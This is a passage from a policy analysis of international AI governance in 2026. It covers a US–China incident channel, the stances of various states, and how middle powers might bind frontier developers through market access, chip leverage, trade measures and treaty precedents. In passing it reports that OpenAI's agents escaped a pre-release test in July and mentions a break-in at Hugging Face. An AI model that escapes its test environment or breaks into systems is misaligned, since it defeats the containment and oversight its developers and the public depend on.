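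Neither version defines an incident. It is unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Associated Press called China's one-page summary of the whole visit "light on details" and reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though some experts thought new working groups could stop problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

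Some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, but they did not promise until 1971 to notify each other immediately of an accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. The AI channel resembles the hotline in 1963, since it exists but there is no published duty to use it. A channel also works only if the other side answers, and China declined a call from the American defence secretary to his Chinese counterpart in February 2023, after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon.

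On 10 November Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and reached the agreement on military decisions. Their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

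### A foundation for others, or a way round them?

For middle powers, the main problem is that the channel connects only the United States and China. If it had existed in July, the United States might have told China about the break-in at Hugging Face, but neither government would have had to tell France. Kenya would also have no right to a warning if a Chinese AI agent broke into a bank in Nairobi. The two superpowers could also agree on a narrow definition of an incident, which other countries would then find hard to broaden.

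The understanding could still help. It shows that the Trump administration will discuss AI accidents with its main rival, even though it rejects global governance. If the two countries agree on how to categorize incidents and test models, other governments could adopt the same categories and methods. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists expansion to international cooperation among the issues the dialogue needs to address.

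The convention on nuclear accidents that states adopted within five months of the Chernobyl accident in 1986 is a good precedent for a wider arrangement. It requires a country to notify others if a nuclear accident might spread radiation across their borders. The United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined. The duty depends on who might be harmed, so small countries benefit as much as large ones.

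Singapore offers the best evidence of how a middle power sees the channel. On 24 September, the day before the announcement, its minister Tan Kiat How said that countries needed communication channels "that remain open, even when competition is intense", according to Lee. A month later, Prime Minister Wong proposed a pilot for sharing incident reports that any interested country could join. Singapore evidently favours such channels but does not expect a bilateral one to be enough. The Center on International Cooperation takes a similar view. It treats the US–China deal, coalitions of like-minded states and the UN's own bodies as three separate efforts that might eventually come together at the UN.

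Other countries therefore cannot yet build on the channel. They could if the two governments published their categories or warned third countries, but neither government has promised to do so.

### Russia

Russia's deputy ambassador told the Council on 23 September that reducing AI's risks requires, first of all, human control over what it does. He added that states should decide on these controls nationally, and that any dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus, according to Shang and Tan. Russia's position has changed slightly, since it now accepts that there are risks to reduce, whereas in 2023 it questioned whether enough was known about AI's dangers to treat it as a threat to global stability.

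Consensus is the most important condition because it would let Russia block any decision by itself, as it can in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. In the General Assembly, Russia would have only one vote. Russia has no frontier developer, and sanctions make it harder to buy the chips it would need, so a consensus rule would give it much more influence over an agreement than its AI industry does.

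Russia's insistence on intergovernmental talks would reduce the role of companies and scientists, who can take part in the Global Dialogue. Its preference for purely national controls would be hard to reconcile with an institution that verified countries' compliance. Russia voted for the members of the Scientific Panel, but the Panel cannot tell any government what to do. Russia and the United States both want to keep control of AI national, though Russia is more willing to take part in UN bodies.

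The same division appeared a year earlier, when Council members disagreed over whether to centralise governance or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

### Why absence from the Call proves little

The 12 states that joined the Call for Control between its launch and 20 November presumably did not oppose it in September. Norway and Finland gathered some of the first signatures by text message, so a government that had not signed might not have been asked, might have wanted more time, or might have preferred its own initiative.

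The Paris Declaration of 9 November is better evidence. Four of its signatories (France, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain) had not been on the Call's launch list, and it makes firmer promises on some points, such as compliance with national safety standards. But absence from a list does not show quiet support either, and India, Brazil and South Korea were on neither.

**India and Brazil** backed global AI governance with the UN at its core and in accordance with national laws in July 2025, in a joint statement by BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. South Africa and the United Arab Emirates also belong to BRICS and signed the Call for Control at launch, so a government can support both the BRICS statement and the Call.

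India has generally preferred voluntary measures. Its national guidelines of November 2025 advised against a separate AI law for now, and the summit it hosted in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on access and development. But India also joined the Seoul agreement to develop shared risk thresholds, and in 2025 its prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for a collective effort on governance and standards. India voted against a 2023 General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which suggests caution about new rules for its armed forces but is weaker evidence of its view of civilian models.

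Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, told the General Assembly in 2024 that AI needed intergovernmental governance in which every state had a seat. That December, Brazil's Senate passed a bill that would regulate AI according to risk. Brazil did not sign Norway and Finland's call, perhaps partly because they launched it in the last two weeks of Brazil's election campaign.

**Japan** started the G7's Hiroshima process on AI in 2023, helped to fund the Scientific Panel's first report and signed the Paris Declaration. In February 2025 it also signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, so it has no general objection to binding AI treaties, although that convention is mainly about human rights, not frontier safety.

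**South Korea** co-hosted the Seoul summit and chaired the Council's 2025 debate on AI. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers of models above a compute threshold to assess and reduce their risks. South Korea is therefore further along in regulating AI than several countries that did sign the Call, including Norway, which is still preparing its own AI law.

**Britain** is the non-signatory whose position is closest to the Call. Its foreign secretary backed regulation at France's Council meeting, and it has signed the Paris Declaration, the Council of Europe's convention and a cooperation statement with Norway. Its prime minister wants to broker a global agreement through the G20, which may explain why he did not sign someone else's text. Britain also has to protect its close relationship with American developers, whose models its AI Security Institute tests before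 release.

### Positions on four questions

The first column of answers covers the UN's role in general, and the other three cover frontier AI. "No public position" means that the state took no clear position in the speeches, votes and signed texts discussed above, though a minister may have done so elsewhere.

| State | UN role | Mandatory testing | International institution | Binding treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
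| China | Wants the UN as the main channel | Requires assessments of public services at home; no public position on an international duty | Has supported UN discussions of one since 2023; founded its own organisation in 2026 | No public position |
| Russia | Accepts intergovernmental talks by consensus | Wants states to decide nationally | No public position, but wants controls to remain national | No public position |
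| India | Backed a central UN role with BRICS | Prefers voluntary measures at home | No public position | No public position |
| Brazil | Backed a central UN role with BRICS | Senate passed a risk-based bill; no public position on an international duty | Wants intergovernmental governance with a seat for every state; form unspecified | No public position |
| Japan | Helped to fund the Scientific Panel | Promised to comply with national standards, with independent evaluation | No public position | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention; no public position on a UN treaty |
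| South Korea | Took AI to the Security Council in 2025 | Requires risk assessment of the largest models at home | No public position | No public position |
| United Kingdom | Took AI to the Security Council in 2023 | Promised to comply with national standards, with independent evaluation | No public position | Signed the Council of Europe's AI convention; wants a global agreement, legal form unspecified |

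## Can an agreement work without the United States and China?

Middle powers could probably use an agreement of their own to set conditions on the AI models sold in their countries, but they could not use it to limit what American and Chinese companies train. They also have stronger forms of pressure, including control over materials and machines that chipmakers need, but using these against the United States would be expensive and might not work for long.

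### The objection

A treaty binds only its parties. If every country except the United States and China joined a convention, it would limit training on only about a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters. The parties would have no right to inspect the rest, and nearly all the leading developers would be subject to governments that had made no commitments under the convention.

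The absence of the United States and China is a strong objection to a treaty that depends on duties for governments. It is a weaker objection to rules for companies, because a state can regulate anyone who does business on its territory. An American developer that sells in Germany has to follow German rules even if the United States has joined no treaty. Parties might also influence outsiders by withholding supplies, restricting trade, or making some conduct so disreputable that outsiders avoid it too.

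### Market access

The EU's AI Act already applies to foreign companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU. The rules for these models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more. A company with a turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

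The American developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply with the EU's AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to obey the Act when it sells a model in the EU. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

Single countries have also had some success in regulating foreign AI companies. Italy's privacy regulator made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there in March 2023, and the service returned about four weeks later with an age check and clearer information about its use of data. In February 2025 South Korea stopped new downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's app, which returned in April after the company changed its privacy practices. Both cases concerned privacy rules, which cost companies little to follow, so they are weaker evidence that a company would delay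 a valuable model for months of safety tests.

Safety tests have one advantage over privacy rules because their benefits are hard to confine to one market. If a developer fixes a dangerous weakness in a model to satisfy the EU, customers in Kenya will usually get the repaired model too. However, the developer could release the model in the United States before Europe, as Google did with its Bard chatbot in 2023. In the meantime, an agent running in the United States could attack a French company.

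Market rules also tend to apply too late. The AI Act excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so it is doubtful whether the Act covered the test from which OpenAI's agents escaped in July. An agreement could close part of this gap by making sales conditional on the developer's earlier conduct. For example, before selling a model in a member country, a developer might have to show that it had tested the model in a secure environment and reported any escapes.

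Market rules also do little about models that anyone can download from a server abroad.

The value of the market depends on who joins. The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together have a slightly larger economy than the United States. A developer would struggle to justify to investors giving up all six markets to avoid a test.

### The chip supply chain

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses several strategies for countries that cannot lead in AI. One is to specialise in part of the supply chain and become indispensable there, which Chatham House sees as a source of leverage. Three countries already have such a position in chips.

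| Country | What its companies supply | How soon a cut-off would hurt chipmakers | Main cost to the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest patterns on chips and have no substitute | Years for new machines; sooner if ASML stopped servicing old ones | Lost sales, and a dispute over the American parts in the machines |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive coatings for advanced chips, and most of the machines that apply them | Probably months, because the coatings do not keep for long | Harm to customers in Taiwan and South Korea |
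| South Korea | Most of the fast memory that AI processors need | Probably months | Chips made up about a quarter of its exports in 2025 |

Taiwan would be at least as important, because TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI processors. But Taiwan is not a UN member and depends on American support against China, so it is unlikely to join a coalition that wants to pressure the United States.

Export controls on chipmaking equipment can work. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, and Chinese chipmakers still trail TSMC. In 2023 the Netherlands and Japan restricted other equipment. But the two countries did all this at American urging and with American help. If they turned the same controls against the United States, it could retaliate through ASML's supply chain, since the light source for the company's most advanced machines comes from San Diego.

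Even a dispute over much simpler chips can be costly. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order after seven weeks.

Customers also look for other suppliers when a government cuts them off. After Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking materials to South Korea in 2019, South Korea supported its own producers and bought elsewhere. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of a policy researcher's advice, warns that the United States will likewise rebuild the capacity at home and remove the bottleneck unless middle powers make their factories good enough to work closely with frontier AI.

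A cut-off would slow the growth of American computing power, but a company could still train a new frontier model on the millions of processors already in its data centres.

South Korean memory makers know how much fast memory they ship and to whom, and each AI processor needs a known amount. If South Korea required these companies to report their shipments in confidence, the members of an agreement could estimate, without American or Chinese permission, how many new AI processors the world was producing. This would help with a chip registry, though it would not show what anyone was using the processors for.

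### Trade measures against non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known case of a treaty that used trade restrictions to gain members. From 1990 its parties could not import the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they could not export them to non-parties. They later restricted imports of some products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party could avoid these restrictions by showing that it followed the protocol's limits.

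The restrictions gave exporting countries a good reason to join, and South Korea did so in 1992. China and India joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' costs. Every UN member is now a party.

Middle powers would be in a much weaker position than the members of the Montreal Protocol were. The United States and the main European economies belonged to the protocol from the start, so its members controlled most of the relevant trade and outsiders had to worry about losing it. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI agreement, the outsiders would have the best models and most of the computing power. A member that refused to trade with them might hurt itself more than it hurt them.

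Outside countries can resist conditions on market access, as the EU found when it included foreign airlines in its carbon market in 2012. The rule applied to flights to and from European airports. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply, and China held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The EU suspended the rule for intercontinental flights before the first payments fell due. Congress could similarly forbid American AI developers to give foreign testers access to their models.

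The protocol's exemption for outsiders that follow the rules would still be worth copying, but it could cover companies as well as countries. An American developer that passed the tests would then have the same access as a Canadian one. This would make the measure easier to defend under trade law, which is more tolerant of safety rules that treat domestic and foreign suppliers alike. It would also give each developer a reason to comply even if its government opposed the agreement.

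### What the landmine ban changed

The ban on anti-personnel mines is the most encouraging precedent for changing the behaviour of countries that don't join an agreement. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the ban. More than 50 countries once made these mines, and roughly 40 of them have stopped. Parties have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade almost ended. The United States stopped making them in 1997 and has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War.

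It is hard to say how much the treaty changed American policy, because Congress had already stopped exports of the mines in 1992, five years before the treaty existed. The restraint also did not last. In 2024 the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, a party to the ban.

Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants of war fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, but have since risen. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) puts the 2025 total at at least 6,929, the highest since 2020, and links it to new use, production and acquisition of mines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise mainly to Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the ban.

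*The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (Global Rift, 2026) reports that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have withdrawn from the treaty. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. All five countries border Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine says it has "suspended" the treaty during the war, but according to Global Rift, Canada, the UN and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. By November 2026, Euronews was reporting in the headline of *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) that Europe was planning anti-personnel mines again.

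More than 150 countries remain in the treaty, and mine clearance continues. *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), from the mine-clearance charity MAG, puts the totals for 2025 at 163 square kilometres cleared and 115,000 anti-personnel mines destroyed. So the treaty still protects many people, even though it has not stopped Russia from using mines or kept Russia's neighbours from leaving.

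Mines were also fairly easy to give up. They were cheap, armies could often manage without them, and no government expected them to transform its economy. American and Chinese leaders expect much more from frontier AI. But most middle powers have no frontier models to give up, so they would be less tempted than Finland to leave an agreement because a rival had kept what they had given up. They would more likely leave because the United States had threatened their trade or their access to its models.

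### The nuclear ban and military AI

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a closer comparison, because the states outside it regard the banned technology as vital. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained, although both later signed the Call for Control. The treaty came into force in January 2021 and has more than 70 parties, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China's arsenal grew from about 350 warheads in 2021 to 600 in 2025.

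There is little sign so far that the treaty has changed what nuclear-armed governments build. Supporters can point out that some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons, and can argue that stigma takes decades to work. But a norm that takes decades to work would be of little use for frontier AI.

States have also tried to establish norms for AI in war. The table below compares support for non-binding texts on the subject. The UN voting data come from Bruun and colleagues.

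| Text | Date | Support | The United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit call to action on military AI, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 states | Both endorsed it |
| Summit blueprint on military AI, Seoul | September 2024 | 61 states | The United States endorsed it; China did not |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons | December 2025 | 164 for, 6 against, 7 abstentions | The United States voted against; China abstained |
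| General Assembly resolution on military AI | December 2025 | 167 for, 5 against, 5 abstentions | The United States voted against; China neither opposed it nor abstained |
| Summit declaration on military AI, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 states present | Neither signed |

The large majorities in the General Assembly show that most governments will support rules over American and Russian objections when doing so requires little of them. Bruun and colleagues note that the United States voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons before opposing the 2025 one, and they think its change of administration helps to explain the switch. The 2025 resolution still passed by a large majority, but it only encouraged "further exchanges" and did not oblige any government to give up a weapon.

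The summit figures are less encouraging. Support fell from 61 states to 35 in less than 18 months, and the United States stopped endorsing the texts. The fall shows how quickly a voluntary coalition can shrink, but it does not prove that other governments followed the American example, because the texts were different.

The formal talks on autonomous weapons made some progress before they stalled. In September 2025, 42 states called the draft text a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70. On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

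The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries then wanted legally binding rules soon. The November meeting only extended the talks. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that the final text directs states to "elaborate" an instrument, not to "negotiate" one, and that states dropped the words "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence. Rauf thinks the states that most want binding rules are increasingly willing to write them elsewhere if these talks stay blocked.

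Middle powers would face the same choice over frontier AI as the landmine campaign did. They could accept a weak text to keep every state in the negotiations, or write a stronger one that the most important states would ignore. The landmine campaign shows that the stronger text can be the better choice, but mainly when the states that don't join can do without what it restricts.

### A plan to make the superpowers join

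Amadori and colleagues (2025), in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, set out a much more forceful strategy. They want middle powers to stop anyone from developing superintelligence, including the superpowers, and they do not assume that either superpower will cooperate at first. Their plan works roughly like this:

1. States sign a binding agreement, which takes effect once the signatories have at least 20 per cent of the world's GDP and 20 per cent of its population.
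2. Members restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
3. Members agree in advance on red lines for AI research and on a penalty for crossing each one. The penalties rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation, and all members impose them together.
4. In extreme cases, members treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right to defend themselves before it succeeds.
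5. As more countries join, staying outside becomes more expensive. Eventually one superpower joins because this would badly weaken its rival, and the rival then has to follow.

Members would check compliance with a separate set of verification rules, such as those in the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The plan depends on Amadori and colleagues' view that once a country has automated the main bottlenecks in AI research, its lead can only grow until it can dominate everyone else. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion paper, argues that access to AI capabilities would overwhelmingly determine what happens between states. Middle powers would then have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty, a strategy the team calls the "Vassal's Wager". If this view is right, even a very costly embargo could be worthwhile. A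 government that expects slower progress, or several countries at roughly the same level, has much less reason to take the risk.

The trigger is also harder to reach than it looks. By a rough calculation, the 20 states that signed the Call for Control at its launch have about 16 per cent of the world's GDP but only 6 per cent of its population. Adding India would raise these shares to about 20 and 24 per cent. Without India, the coalition would need to add a group such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh. India prefers voluntary measures, and the other five have more urgent uses for their diplomatic influence than an embargo on American AI.

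The agreement would be most vulnerable to division among its members. Shared penalties are supposed to spread the cost of retaliation, but the United States could offer one member cheap chips and threaten another with tariffs. Each defection would leave the remaining members with a larger share of that cost. Heavy penalties for leaving might help, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

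The fourth step has legal and practical problems too. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack on any ordinary reading. The United States and China also have nuclear weapons, so a threat of force from the coalition would not be very credible.

Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that, although economic pressure might be enough if the coalition formed early, a superpower that believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory. This makes the plan hard to carry out, because governments are most likely to accept the sacrifices it requires when the danger looks close, which is also when economic pressure may no longer work.

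*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* instead proposes starting with the United States and China, as the first members of an executive council that governs the agreement. The council would be small so that it could act quickly, and other states could join if they had significant power or specific leverage over AI. This avoids a confrontation with the superpowers, but middle powers would have to wait for two governments that have shown no wish to stop.

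### Working with the United States instead

Some analysts would rather use middle powers' leverage to bargain with the United States. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, an essay from the research group Forethought, argues that the United States needs its allies to beat China and that these allies should make their help conditional. Under this proposal, the allies would first try to keep up economically and militarily. They would also press for limits on how the United States uses its most powerful systems. For example, they would demand to see the specifications for AI models used in the American government and ask for military AI that obeys international law.

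This strategy is more realistic than an embargo for countries such as Japan and South Korea, which host American troops. But according to the essay, allies will have less leverage the longer they wait, because the United States will pull further ahead. The strategy also does little for Kenya or Barbados, and China would hardly see the resulting rules as neutral.

If bargaining fails, Leicht proposes that allies build their own frontier model. He estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. That four-year total is less than the largest American technology companies plan to spend on infrastructure in 2026 alone, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* says that no coalition of middle powers can come close to matching them. An allied model would reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, but it would also add another developer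 to the race that the Call for Control aims to bring under control.

### The risk of retaliation

The United States has used economic pressure against digital rules it dislikes. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and Canada dropped the tax two days later. That August he threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American companies. The United States has also objected to treaties it had not joined. In 2020 it wrote to countries that had ratified the nuclear ban treaty and urged them to withdraw.

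The United States' most direct leverage over AI would be its control of access to models and chips. If a coalition threatened to exclude American models, the United States might cut off access first, as it did for Anthropic's two best models in June 2026. Hospitals and companies in the member countries would feel the effects immediately, while American developers would lose revenue more gradually.

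Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* argues that the United States has more leverage when it negotiates with countries separately than when it faces a united group. It also warns that a coalition in which every member has a veto can move only as fast as its least ambitious member. An AI agreement could address both problems by using majority votes and requiring members to help any member that suffers retaliation. Governments would have to agree to these rules before the first dispute, because few would volunteer to share another country's losses afterwards.

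### Could Britain organise a coalition?

Britain is an obvious candidate to coordinate the work. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) says middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate and Britain should help them do so. In December, Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) added that Britain could use its G20 presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control, but needs the United States and China on board.

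The United States and China both belong to the G20, which normally works by consensus. Britain could use its presidency to seek a modest text that both would accept, such as common categories for AI incidents. It would have to pursue anything they rejected with a smaller group outside the G20.

Britain's main asset is its AI Security Institute, but *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered the institute access to Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026), the institute's access had depended on the goodwill of American companies and, officials suspect, of the US government. Britain could reduce this dependence by making access for testers a legal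 condition of sale, ideally together with the EU and Japan.

### Which route has the best evidence?

Market access has the best record of the four routes. Large developers have changed their products and signed up to detailed rules to keep selling in Europe, and Italy and South Korea each got results acting alone. Trade measures could support this route if they gave compliant foreign companies full access. Almost all the evidence for cutting off chip supplies comes from cases where the United States was helping. Norms have changed outsiders' conduct when the outsiders had little to lose, but the American and Chinese governments believe they have a lot to lose on frontier AI.

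An agreement built on market access could start with a common set of tests, a duty to report serious incidents, and a rule that members accept each other's test results. Developers would benefit in return, because they would have to satisfy one set of requirements instead of 30. Such an agreement would not stop a company from training a dangerous model for its own use or for the American government.

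Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global governance may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, a smaller agreement would also be useful because the United States and China could then join it without spending years on a new text. Its members would already have a working system for incident reports, trained evaluators and tested definitions.
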